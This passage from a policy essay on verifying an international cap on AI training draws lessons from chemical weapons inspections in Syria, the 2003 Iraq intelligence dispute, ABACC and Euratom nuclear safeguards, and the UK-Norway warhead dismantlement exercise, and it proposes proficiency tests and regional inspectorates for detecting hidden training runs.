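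The members nevertheless decided to reward the new government. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that, under the 2021 decision, Syria's rights would have stayed suspended until it had met all the demands of 2020. In November 2025 the members let the Council consider progress instead. Syria added the newly found weapons and sites to its declaration in June 2026, and on 9 July the Council restored its rights by consensus, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. DW reports that 67 states sponsored the decision.

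In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs discovered in May. Its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said in a speech that this was the OPCW's first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. She added that in early November a team had identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using such weapons. Syria's state news agency reported the speech in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

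The secretariat's analysts had been right for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the missing weapons until a different government let them look. Inspectors under an AI agreement could likewise show that a country's purchase records don't match its declared chips without knowing where the missing chips are.

### A proficiency test for AI evidence

An AI secretariat could test national teams in much the same way. It would run known work on AI chips, record the chips' current and the site's power use, and send the recordings to each team. Some recordings would include training hidden among permitted inference, just as chemicals are added to a soil sample. Others would include only permitted work and serve as blanks. Each team would have to say which recordings included training, estimate how many FLOP the training used, and show its reasoning.

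The organisers should disguise some of the training, since even Kimpson's faulty monitor detected the obvious kind. They should also fail any team that reports training in a blank, because in real life that mistake could lead to sanctions against an innocent state.

FLOP estimates would need a different kind of grade, because a team could always be right by giving an enormous range. The score should depend on both how narrow the range is and whether it contains the true figure. Some tests, like the dispute over the 20,000 chips, should have no clear answer, and the highest score should go to a team that says so.

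Repeated tests would matter as much as they do in chemistry. A team that could recognise only 80% of hidden training runs would still have a 21% chance of finding all of them in a test that contained seven, but less than a 1% chance of doing so three times in a row.

Entering a test like this would cost less than it does for chemists, because the organisers can copy a recording as often as they like and nobody has to handle poison. A national computing centre or a university could take part, so more than 24 states might eventually pass. However, teams would need regular practice on new recordings, because new chips and software change the electrical pattern of training, whereas a nerve agent's chemical signature stays the same. Only a few companies and governments could make realistic recordings from a frontier-sized site. The OPCW has different laboratories prepare and evaluate its tests,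 and an AI secretariat could do the same with computing centres so that no one country always knows the answers.

Such a test would mostly measure the AI equivalent of chemical analysis. The organisers could test custody with a practice inspection, in which they tampered with a seal or hid a large battery between the meter and the chips to see whether the team noticed. Inference is harder to test, since a team would have to decide from mixed and partly false evidence whether a government had broken the cap. Invented cases could still give the team feedback that real accusations seldom do, because the organisers would know the right answer and could tell the team when it had believed the wrong side.

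## Iraq 2002–03: judging another government's intelligence

In early 2003 the United States and Britain told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Six undecided temporary members, Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, had to judge the accusation, with a war depending on the answer. A resolution needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Spain and Bulgaria supported the United States and Britain, which left them needing five of the six undecided votes, by Dawn's count.

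In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously passed resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to disarm and sent inspectors back after four years away. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear weapons work. UNMOVIC, a UN body under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered missiles and chemical and biological weapons. On 24 February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, quotes the draft, which stated simply that Iraq had failed to take its last chance.

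Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had presented the main evidence on 5 February. The record of the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003) shows that he played intercepted telephone calls, displayed satellite photographs and cited informants. He admitted that the photographs were hard to interpret, even for him, and that he couldn't tell the Council everything the United States knew. The other ministers replied the same day, in speeches the chairman asked them to keep to seven minutes. Angola's minister called the intelligence compelling. Cameroon's called it troubling and asked for time for the inspectors to verify it. The ministers of Mexico and Pakistan hoped it would help the inspectors' work.

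### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across. It was accused of wanting them as rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, said the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". According to a report cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), her staff had learned months earlier that the US government's leading nuclear experts thought the tubes were probably for small artillery rockets.

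Powell was more careful, telling the Council that most American experts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, but that others agreed with Iraq that they were for rockets. He argued that the tolerances (how far a tube may differ from its specified size) were much tighter than the United States required for similar rockets, and that later batches were even more precise. He asked why anyone would take such trouble over something that would soon blow up. He also pointed out, correctly, that Iraq was forbidden to buy the tubes for any purpose.

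Specialists at three American nuclear laboratories had already rejected the CIA's argument. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they found that the tubes' dimensions were far from ideal for centrifuges, and that the dimensions and alloy were identical to those of tubes Iraq had acquired for rockets in the 1980s. But the CIA had experts too. National Review describes a team of veterans from Oak Ridge, one of the same laboratories, who had built centrifuges and judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. A government that asked only whether the experts had relevant experience could have sided with either group.

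The IAEA could investigate in Iraq. Its inspectors visited the rocket factories and stores, took samples, interviewed staff and read the purchase contracts. It also assembled an international team of experts in making centrifuges. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, which ElBaradei delivered on 7 March, gives an answer to Powell's question. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets they wanted to copy. The copies worked badly, the project stalled several times, and each committee that reviewed it changed the specifications. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to manage the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

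The Council had heard doubts long before this. The IAEA reported in January that the tubes appeared consistent with rockets and were not directly suitable for centrifuges. ElBaradei repeated this on 27 January, nine days before Powell spoke. The agency's opinion was provisional, since in February it was still asking Iraq to explain the tolerances, but it gave the six governments a second opinion to compare with Powell's.

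Powell maintained his position on 7 March, replying that a European country had supplied new evidence against the rocket explanation, according to the United Nations (2003) summary of the meeting. He also reminded the Council that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from clearing Iraq when it learned of a large secret nuclear programme. This was a fair warning about inspectors in general, but it did not account for the rocket files.

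The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, had reached the right answer by choosing well between outside experts. Its dissent, reproduced in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, accepted the Energy Department's technical judgement and found the opposing arguments unpersuasive. This supports the weak form of the claim about preconditions, in which a state only needs to know enough to judge those who check. But INR could read both sides' arguments. The Carnegie Endowment found that the public version of the American intelligence estimate mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed, when entire agencies did. A foreign ministry that relied on that version would have underestimated the dispute.

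### The uranium from Niger

The other claim was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* traces it to CIA reports from October 2001 and February 2002 about an agreement with Niger for several tons of uranium. The British government published a version of the claim in a September 2002 dossier, and the State Department named Niger that December. Powell left the claim out of the nuclear part of his presentation.

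The IAEA asked governments for details of the uranium claim in January 2003, and ElBaradei told the Council on 27 January that it still did not have enough information. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a note dated 11 March, records that the United States handed over the documents behind the claim in February and expressed concern about whether they were genuine.

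The inspectors could test the documents without nuclear physics. They questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger, which both denied any deal, and compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine letters from several offices of Niger's government. Scoop's *CIA Warned White House Last Oct That Iraq/Uranium Claims Based On Forged Docs* describes some of the mistakes. The president's signature looked childlike, and a letter dated October 2000 carried the letterhead of a 1980s military government and the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were not authentic.

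French-speaking Guinea or Cameroon could probably have found such mistakes with a few calls to Niger's capital, if anyone had shown them the papers. The United States took longer, even though it had far more analysts. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that INR analysts doubted the papers by October 2002, but that a Senate committee faulted the CIA for not obtaining and examining them until much later. According to a declassified Department of Justice document, the CIA did not receive translations until 7 February 2003, and these did not convey the errors in format and grammar.

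Although the Niger documents were forged, a British commission under Lord Butler found in 2004 that Britain had credible intelligence from several sources that Iraqi officials had sought uranium in Niger in 1999 (*Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*, Los Angeles Times). Iraq had acknowledged that an official visited Niger that year but denied trying to buy uranium. A state could therefore have correctly rejected the documents and still been unsure whether Iraq had tried to buy uranium.

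### Turning secret tips into evidence

A government may have good reasons to withhold intelligence, since revealing an intercepted call can end the interception and revealing an informant can get someone killed. Inspectors can partly solve this problem, because if a government gives them an address, they can report what they find there without knowing who supplied the tip.

The inspectors in Iraq depended heavily on such help. About a dozen countries gave UNMOVIC information, and ElBaradei repeatedly asked for "actionable" intelligence, meaning details his teams could follow up. The inspectors chose other sites themselves from satellite images and their own records from the 1990s. By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, taken air and water samples, and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

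A tip can be accurate even if the accuser misunderstands what it leads to. In January 2003 inspectors searched a scientist's home and found about 2,000 pages of documents. Powell told the Council that intelligence had led them there, and presented the find as dramatic confirmation that Iraq was hiding weapons files. Nine days after his speech, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003) described the documents as apparently the scientist's personal files, mostly about lasers, including old work on enriching uranium. The documents referred only to activities and sites that the agency already knew about.

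Accusers can also explain away an inspection that finds nothing. Powell showed photographs of bunkers at Taji that he said had held chemical weapons until Iraq cleaned them up just before inspectors arrived, and he suggested that someone had warned Iraq. If a government thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, and believes that a guilty state could clear a site in time in 80% of cases, finding one clean site should lower its estimate of guilt only from 50% to 44%. Finding ten clean sites should lower it to about 10%, provided that the chances of clearing each site in time are independent. If a spy had told Iraq about all ten visits, the ten results would be little stronger evidence than one. UNMOVIC's report that it had seen no convincing evidence of advance warning was therefore important for interpreting all its other results.

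### Spying through UN inspectors

UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, had inspected Iraq since 1991 with experts on loan from governments. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes one operation, in which American technicians who installed and ran UNSCOM's monitoring equipment hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with its search for weapons. American officials told Time they had never misused the inspectors, though one White House aide said spying on Iraq had been UNSCOM's whole purpose.

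Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, reported that UN officials feared the scandal would end the inspections in Iraq and endanger other disarmament work. The scandal was one cause of UNSCOM's end. Iraq had also obstructed the inspectors for years, and they had already left before American and British bombing in December 1998, but the scandal gave Iraq a good argument against letting them return. The Council voted to replace UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. Inspectors did not work in Iraq under these mandates again until November 2002.

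This still put the undecided governments at a disadvantage in 2003. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, delivered on 27 January, acknowledged that the agency, working from a distance, had been unable to reach any conclusion about Iraq's compliance after 1998. The best recent information came from the intelligence services of governments that wanted the Council to act. The hidden antennas are also a precedent for the fear that a network tap in an AI data centre might contain a secret function.

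### What moved the undecided six

The inspectors' findings on the tubes and Niger do not seem to have decided anyone's position. In the UN's summaries of the 7 March speeches, none of the six mentioned either claim. Chile and Cameroon said that Iraq was still cooperating too little. Mexico worried about divisions in the Council and the effect on financial markets. Pakistan saw no imminent threat and argued that delay would do much less harm than war. All six wanted the Council to agree on a common position.

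This favours the view that politics mattered more than technical capacity, as does the behaviour of better-equipped states. France had its own intelligence services and told the Council in February that Iraq might well hold anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it opposed the war. Bulgaria called Powell's evidence compelling and supported the draft resolution. Neither government's position depended only on how much it could check.

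Economic pressure does not explain the six governments' behaviour very well either. Dawn's *Where SC members stand* predicted that Chile would support the resolution because it had just finished years of trade negotiations with the United States. But MEED's *Debate on second Iraq resolution continues at UN* reported that Chile's foreign minister said her country could not back the draft as it stood. President Ricardo Lagos also resented the position the permanent members had put Chile in. The Iraq Inquiry recounts that Lagos told the French president to veto the resolution if he disagreed with it, rather than shift the responsibility to others.

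The inspectors' second opinion probably still helped. Pakistan said their assessments were critical to the Council's judgement, and a weak state can more safely ask for further inspections than say an American minister is wrong. But ElBaradei could assess only the nuclear part of the accusation. Blix had found no proof of current chemical or biological weapons activity, though many questions remained unanswered, and he said resolving them would take months. Even a government that fully trusted the inspectors could not have been sure in March that Iraq was innocent.

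In mid-March Chile tried to secure some of that time by proposing to give Iraq three weeks or 30 days to meet a list of demands, after which the Council would judge the results together. The Iraq Inquiry quotes Blix's explanation that Chile insisted on the Council keeping this role, while the United States would not give up its claimed right to act alone. The sponsors abandoned their resolution on 17 March, and the invasion began on 20 March. The American ambassador said that the vote would have been close (UN News, 2003), but nobody can know how the six would have voted. France had in any case promised to block a resolution that automatically authorised force.

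In May all six voted for resolution 1483, which recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers (SIPRI 2016). They had evidently decided to work with the result of the invasion, though their votes did not mean they approved of it.

### A secret training run and sources nobody can show

Suppose the ally in the opening example has no photograph this time. It says an informant and an intercepted call prove that a third state has secretly trained a model above the cap, but it can't reveal either. The government could ask the ally to give the treaty's inspectors something they can check, such as a building's address, the dates of the run or the serial numbers of some chips. If the ally refuses to do even this in private, the government has little reason to vote for sanctions.

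Iraq broke the rules by trying to buy the aluminum tubes, whatever it wanted them for. Similarly, if an AI treaty required states to declare their H100s, a hall of undeclared ones would be a breach, and a government could condemn it without accepting that anyone had trained a forbidden model.

The forged Niger papers named the wrong foreign minister. A forger with a modern language model would be unlikely to make that mistake, so inspectors should not expect to catch a forged invoice by reading it carefully. They would need to compare a leaked invoice with genuine ones from the chip company's records, which would require the company's cooperation.

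An inspection that found nothing would also prove less than it did in Iraq. Enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors detect long afterwards, whereas chips used for a training run can be switched to serving customers the next day, and the finished model fits on a few disks. Inspectors would have to rely more on logs and staff, both of which the accused government might control. They would also have little time, because 1,000 chips could finish a run that exceeds the lowest proposed cap in the 30 days that Chile wanted to give Iraq.

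## Regional nuclear inspectorates: Brazil and Argentina, and Euratom

Two groups of states have pooled the work of checking nuclear material. Brazil and Argentina send inspectors into each other's plants through a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). European Union members have delegated the job to Euratom, a supranational body whose inspectors can enter civil nuclear sites in every member state. Both bodies work alongside the IAEA and apply safeguards, which are the accounting, inspections and sensors used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material.

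### Two rivals with similar programmes

Brazil and Argentina each learned to enrich uranium in secret under military rule. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only five states as nuclear powers and requires all its other members to accept IAEA safeguards. Luers explains in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone* that they saw the treaty as a double standard that restricted their access to technology. After both countries returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents toured each other's enrichment plants and their scientists exchanged visits. The scientists designed a system of mutual inspections, and officials turned it into a treaty.

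The two governments signed that treaty in July 1991. It limits them to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and gives ABACC the right to check all nuclear material in both countries. A commission with two members from each country governs the agency, which cannot fine anyone or close a plant. If one country seriously breaches the treaty, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations.

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a small organisation. Its secretariat has six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, supported by 11 administrative staff. The two countries swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. The 100 inspectors work most of the year in their own country's nuclear industry, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions. Inspectors from each country inspect only the other country's sites.

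In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections and 61 visits to check the design of facilities, at about 75 sites. It used only 55 of its inspectors. The 28 Argentines spent about 14 days each on inspections in Brazil, and the 27 Brazilians spent about six days each in Argentina. Together they did 543 days of inspection, as much as two or three people working full time for a year. The number of days varies more from year to year than the number of inspections and visits. ABACC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) records 105 inspections and 62 design visits, about as many as in 2024, but they took 949 days.

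The two governments pay equal shares of ABACC's costs. The annual report doesn't give the budget, but judging by the staff numbers, the expertise seems cheap. The industry pays the inspectors to keep up with nuclear technology, so ABACC mainly has to teach them how to inspect. It trained 51 inspectors in 2024 and, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), 81 the year before. This arrangement fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument, because the inspectors go on doing the kind of work they have to judge.

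### One inspection, from declaration to conclusion

Before inspectors visit a Brazilian fuel factory, its operator describes the plant to the Brazilian nuclear authority, including where it stores and measures uranium. ABACC receives the description and sends inspectors to compare it with the building. The operator also reports every shipment, delivery and change in its stock. ABACC processed 579 such reports from Brazil and Argentina in 2024, and it passes the accounts on to the IAEA.

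About once a year, the operator takes inventory. ABACC calls in a few Argentine inspectors, who meet an IAEA team at the factory and coordinate the joint inspection. They audit the factory's books with software that both agencies use. They count the containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation from others and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also check that the seals are intact and review the surveillance camera recordings.

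The inspectors then compare what they found with what the books say should be there:

expected stock = stock at the last count + deliveries − shipments

If the factory had 20 tonnes of uranium at the last count, then received 100 tonnes and shipped 95, it should have 25 tonnes. If the inspectors find 24.98 tonnes, 20 kilograms are missing. Small errors in measuring 100 tonnes could easily explain that. Power-station fuel contains about 4% uranium-235, the kind that matters for weapons, so the missing material would hold 0.8 kilograms of it. The IAEA's threshold for concern with such fuel is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in nearly 1.9 tonnes of this uranium.

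The Argentine inspectors report to ABACC, and the IAEA inspectors report to their headquarters in Vienna. Laboratories analyse the samples, and analysts in each organisation ask the operator about any discrepancies. The two agencies share much of the evidence, but each draws its own conclusion about whether material is missing. ABACC also assesses each year as a whole, and for 2024 it found no evidence that either country had broken the treaty.

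The IAEA takes part because of a second treaty, the Quadripartite Agreement, which Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991. It requires both agencies to avoid duplicating work and to reach independent conclusions. They share cameras, seals and measuring equipment, and ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. The agreement took effect in March 1994, so both countries accepted IAEA inspectors at all their nuclear sites before they joined the NPT, which they had objected to. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

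The case of Brazil and Argentina is the best evidence that states resistant to outsiders may accept a regional body first, though it doesn't prove that ABACC changed their minds. The military governments had already left power, and the two countries had spent years building trust before they created the agency. Luers reports that some experts doubt the model would work elsewhere.

### Euratom: one inspectorate for every member

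Euratom is much older. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded it in 1957, mainly to develop nuclear energy at a time when energy was scarce. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, gives two reasons why the six countries included safeguards. The United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, would sell it only if buyers used it for civilian purposes and kept it traceable. The founders also wanted to prevent West Germany from building nuclear weapons.

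All 27 EU states now belong to Euratom. They have handed their authority over safeguards to the European Commission, which employs the inspectors and pays them from the EU budget. Its rules directly bind the companies that run nuclear sites. A French or Spanish operator sends its nuclear material accounts to the Commission, and its government can't stop it.

Inspectors may enter any place, see any data and question anyone who works with the material, as far as their task requires. If somebody refuses to let them in, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's highest court for an order, who must decide within three days. The Commission can also punish operators, with penalties ranging from a warning to placing the company under outside administration or taking away its nuclear material. Mildenstein lists eight penalties between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, and in the other case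 the Commission put a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration.

The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018) explains that Euratom does much of its checking at a desk. Software checks each operator's declarations for errors. It also matches every declared shipment within the EU with a declared delivery, so Euratom can detect without a visit when material leaves one site and doesn't arrive at another. Inspectors then visit sites to compare the declarations with the operator's records and the actual stock. Most of these visits are announced, but Euratom made 82 inspections at short or no notice in 2020 and 62 in 2021.

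Euratom's inspectors can also draw on the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. *Joint Research Centre's Support to Nuclear Compliance Assurance* describes how the centre develops tools for inspectors, analyses samples and organises proficiency tests. Small members benefit most, because a state with one research reactor could hardly justify its own laboratory but can rely on one that serves the whole EU.

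But relying on a shared body can leave a state without its own capacity. Britain used Euratom as its national system of nuclear accounting and had to build a replacement when it left. By contrast, if Brazil left ABACC, it would still have dozens of trained inspectors working in its nuclear industry.

The two models also differ in how members learn about each other's nuclear activities. Argentine engineers have measured Brazil's uranium themselves, while a minister in Portugal who wants to know about a plant in Germany has to trust inspectors from the Commission or the IAEA.

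### Can neighbours police themselves?

Critics object that members of a regional inspectorate are checking themselves. Brazil and Argentina have the same number of votes on ABACC's governing commission, and their inspectors come from the industries under inspection. An Argentine inspector who finds a problem in Brazil knows that Brazilians will soon inspect Argentine plants. The two governments could go easy on each other or hide something together. The friendlier they become, the less their inspections should reassure a third country such as Chile.

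The Commission faces a different conflict of interest. Euratom's founding treaty gives it the task of helping the nuclear industry grow, and a scandal at a European plant would make that harder.

Defenders of both systems reply that the IAEA must reach its own conclusions. Its agreement with Euratom requires the IAEA to make independent measurements, while taking into account how well Euratom does its job. It has been difficult from the start to decide how far the IAEA can rely on Euratom. In the early years, IAEA inspectors mostly watched Euratom's inspectors, and the IAEA sent as many people as Euratom did. At more sensitive plants, the two formed joint teams, which did much of the work twice.

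In 1992 the IAEA and the Commission agreed a new arrangement based on the principle of "one job, one person", under which one inspector carries out each task for both organisations. Quality checks are meant to let each rely on the result. This saves money but makes the IAEA's conclusion less independent. If both organisations use the same faulty reading, their agreement is not evidence that it is correct. The shared cameras in South America carry the same risk unless the IAEA can confirm for itself that nobody has altered the recordings.

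An outside inspector can add to a regional inspectorate's checks, as a European case shows. IAEA inspectors found undeclared nuclear material in one EU member state, using extra rights of access that EU members had accepted in an additional protocol. The operator had earlier reported the material as used up, thrown away or turned into waste, so it no longer appeared in the accounts that Euratom checked. The IAEA passed on what it had found but took no action against the state. The Commission issued a warning to the operator in June 2021.

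Mildenstein presents this as an example of the two systems complementing each other, and argues that it was probably a bookkeeping failure rather than an attempt to divert material. Both points seem fair, but the case also supports the critics, because the regional inspectorate had accepted accounts that were wrong. Euratom does not routinely look for undeclared activities, for example by taking environmental samples, and the additional protocol gives most of that work to the IAEA. A regional body that checks declared AI chips would also miss undeclared ones unless it searched for them.

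### The covered centrifuges at Resende

The worst dispute over access in ABACC's history concerned a plant that Brazil was building at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, to enrich uranium for power stations. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges, which it had hidden behind panels. Brazil said it had developed the design itself and wanted to protect it from industrial espionage. Some foreign critics suspected that Brazil was hiding technology it had obtained from abroad.

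Inspectors need to know how the centrifuges are connected, but not how they work inside. By changing the pipes between them, an operator could produce uranium enriched enough for a bomb. It could also feed in undeclared uranium. Later that year the two sides reached a compromise. Inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, while the machines themselves stayed covered. They could also measure the uranium going in and coming out.

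ABACC's inspectors could not settle the matter for Brazil alone because the IAEA also had to be satisfied, which is some evidence that the IAEA's role is more than a formality. The compromise also shows that inspectors can sometimes check an activity without seeing the technology behind it. Similarly, an AI company might refuse to show inspectors its code or model but accept a power meter and sensors on the chips' cables. As with the centrifuges, the inspectors would have to know how the equipment was connected, because a hidden battery could mask a training run's signal.

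Access has also caused trouble in Europe. The IAEA gives only 24 to 48 hours' notice of some random inspections that Euratom must attend, so Euratom keeps inspectors on stand-by. In some cases the IAEA has arrived without telling the Commission. States also strongly resisted the IAEA's right to make special inspections outside the usual places, and it has seldom used that right, which suggests that treaty powers may be weaker in practice than they look.

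### A European inspectorate for AI

The European Union is the most promising place to try a regional inspectorate for AI. It already has a court, a common budget and 27 governments used to accepting the Commission's inspectors at their nuclear sites. EU law could require every operator of a large cluster to declare its chips, as Euratom requires operators to declare their uranium. The rule would apply equally to European companies and to foreign companies operating in the EU, such as an American cloud company in Ireland.

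Matching shipments would be especially useful because goods cross most borders within the EU without customs checks, so a national customs office might never learn that AI chips had left for another member state. If a warehouse in the Netherlands declared that it had sent 1,000 chips to Spain and the Spanish buyer declared 900, a common register would flag the difference automatically. The chips would need reliable identities, and the two companies could still avoid detection by agreeing to declare the same false figure.

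The Commission would also have to protect business secrets. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) already requires it to make every effort to protect those of nuclear companies. With AI, secrecy would affect whom it could employ. ABACC's part-time inspectors work well because the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear industries trust each other enough. An engineer from one AI company could learn a great deal from a week inside a competitor's data centre, so companies would more easily accept staff from universities and public computing centres.

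The inspectorate could work with few inspectors. If the EU had 30 declared sites, and each needed a team of four for five days twice a year, the visits would take 1,200 person-days a year, or five or six full-time inspectors. The inspectorate would also need analysts, equipment and time for training. A lower cap would bring in smaller clusters and so increase the number of sites.

Euratom's origin suggests a possible motive for creating such a body. European states accepted safeguards partly because the United States would not otherwise sell them nuclear material. Europe now buys most of its AI chips from American companies, and if the United States demanded proof that the chips were not being diverted or misused, European governments might prefer their own inspectors to American ones.

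The main weakness of a European inspectorate is that it would have no right to enter sites in the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute. Its members could be confident that their neighbours were obeying a training cap and still know almost nothing about whether the states most able to break it were complying.

European law applies to some American companies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to notify the Commission if they train a general-purpose model for the European market with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may receive useful documents about a training run in Texas, but those documents wouldn't entitle it to send anyone to count the chips. A model that a company trained in secret and never offered in Europe would fall outside the rule.

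Brazil and Argentina would have more trouble copying their own nuclear model for AI. In 1991 each had reactors, enrichment plants and trained staff, and each had something to fear from the other, so each had reason to open its plants if the other did the same. Two neighbours without frontier labs have much less to offer each other. If only one of them had a large cluster, only that country would be inspected.

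### What neighbours could still share

States with little to inspect at home could still pool the people who judge evidence from elsewhere. Checking an accusation about a training run may take an AI engineer, an electrical engineer, a hardware-security specialist, a satellite analyst and someone who can trace chip sales. A country that can afford only three specialists would lack some of these skills. Ten such countries could together employ 30 people, enough to cover every skill and have specialists check one another's work. The countries could also share the cost of satellite images.

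This team could have worked out the range of possible FLOP for the government in the opening example well within the two weeks, if the ally had allowed the government to show the team the evidence. Intelligence services often forbid such sharing, so a regional group would do better to agree on rules for sharing evidence with its allies before anyone makes an accusation.

A shared laboratory could keep examples of the main AI chips, test current sensors and take apart network taps. It could also audit the software that checks proofs of inference and enter a proficiency test for AI evidence. ABACC's record suggests that a small group can contribute new methods. The agency developed a safer way to sample the uranium gas used in enrichment, by trapping it in small alumina pellets. Laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Belgium and France, and at the IAEA, tested the method, and ABACC first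 used it in a routine inspection in 2024. AI technology changes faster than nuclear technology, so an AI laboratory would have to keep buying new chips to remain useful.

The group could also train joint inspectors, who could practise detecting hidden training runs at even a modest public computing centre. If a global agreement later created its own inspectorate, the region could offer it inspectors who had already worked together. They might then enter an American or Chinese site as members of the global team, which their governments could not arrange by themselves.

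The partners would have to decide in advance what happens when their analysts disagree. ABACC has to satisfy only two governments, but a group of ten would include states with different ties to Washington and Beijing. If the team could publish only what all ten accepted, one government could block an unwelcome finding. A better rule would give every member the evidence and the full analysis, including any dissent, and leave each government to decide how to vote. That would copy the test-ban system on a smaller scale, with the advantage that each country's own specialists would have helped with the analysis.

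## Norwegian inspectors, British warheads and the spread of sensitive knowledge

A regional team can pool its experts, but it can only judge what its hosts allow it to see. Even hosts that obey a treaty may have reasons to hide things, and nuclear warheads are the extreme case. A state that promises to dismantle its warheads may want other countries to confirm that it has, but anyone who examines a warhead closely could learn how to make one.

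In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began looking for a way round this problem. The two governments reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had never before tried to work together on checking the dismantlement of warheads. Scientists from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, its weapons laboratory, worked with four Norwegian laboratories, and VERTIC observed. According to a Norwegian presentation (Hoibraten 2011), the team began with a single warhead out of many because it considered this the easiest task.

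The NPT limits what Britain may show Norway. Article I bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons, and Article II bars those other states from making them or accepting such help. If a Norwegian inspector learned how a British warhead worked, both countries could be in breach, so inspectors can't have free access to warheads even if the two governments trust each other.

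### Dismantling a pretend bomb

The planners invented two countries: Torland, which had ten "Odin" bombs left, and Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland invited Luvania to verify that it had dismantled one of the bombs. To reduce the risk of leaking real secrets, the Norwegians played Torland and the British played the inspectors from Luvania. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and the Norwegians took it apart in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The inspectors came in December 2008 to learn the layout and agree on procedures, and returned in June 2009 for the inspection.

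The inspectors worked under managed access, which means letting outsiders into a secret site under agreed restrictions. Before entering the high-security area, they gave up their phones and watches, and the hosts searched each inspector with a metal detector. Inside, guards escorted them and covers hid sensitive objects. They wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read at the end of each visit. Torland supplied all the equipment, and its staff were supposed to take every measurement while the inspectors watched.

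Since the inspectors could not look inside the bomb, they focused on tracking it. They swept the rooms for hidden radioactive material and put seals on the inside of the building. After each stage of dismantling, they tested the container that supposedly held the bomb's core and made sure the other containers held nothing radioactive. To stop the hosts from swapping a seal, they mixed glitter into glue, spread it on the seal and photographed the random pattern. Later they flicked between the old and new photographs on their own computer, so that any change would stand out.

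The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the declared process, but the inspection had many weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, so some of them could have taken measurements unsupervised. The covers that protected Torland's secrets could also have hidden a second radioactive source, or a shielded container for smuggling the core away.

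The inspectors in the exercise had no way to confirm that the object was an Odin bomb to begin with, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the initialization problem. If Torland had started with a fake, the inspectors would have guarded the fake for days while the real bomb stayed in a bunker. Serial numbers and censored records helped a little, but Torland had supplied them. The two governments concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help maintain the chain of custody, but that its role in solving the initialization problem was unclear.

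### A box with a green and a red light

To test the containers, the teams used an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object but shows inspectors only an agreed result. Its detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming from a container, which vary with the radioactive material inside. A small computer compared these energies with those of the declared material, lit a green or red light and deleted the data. The light was green all four times in the exercise.

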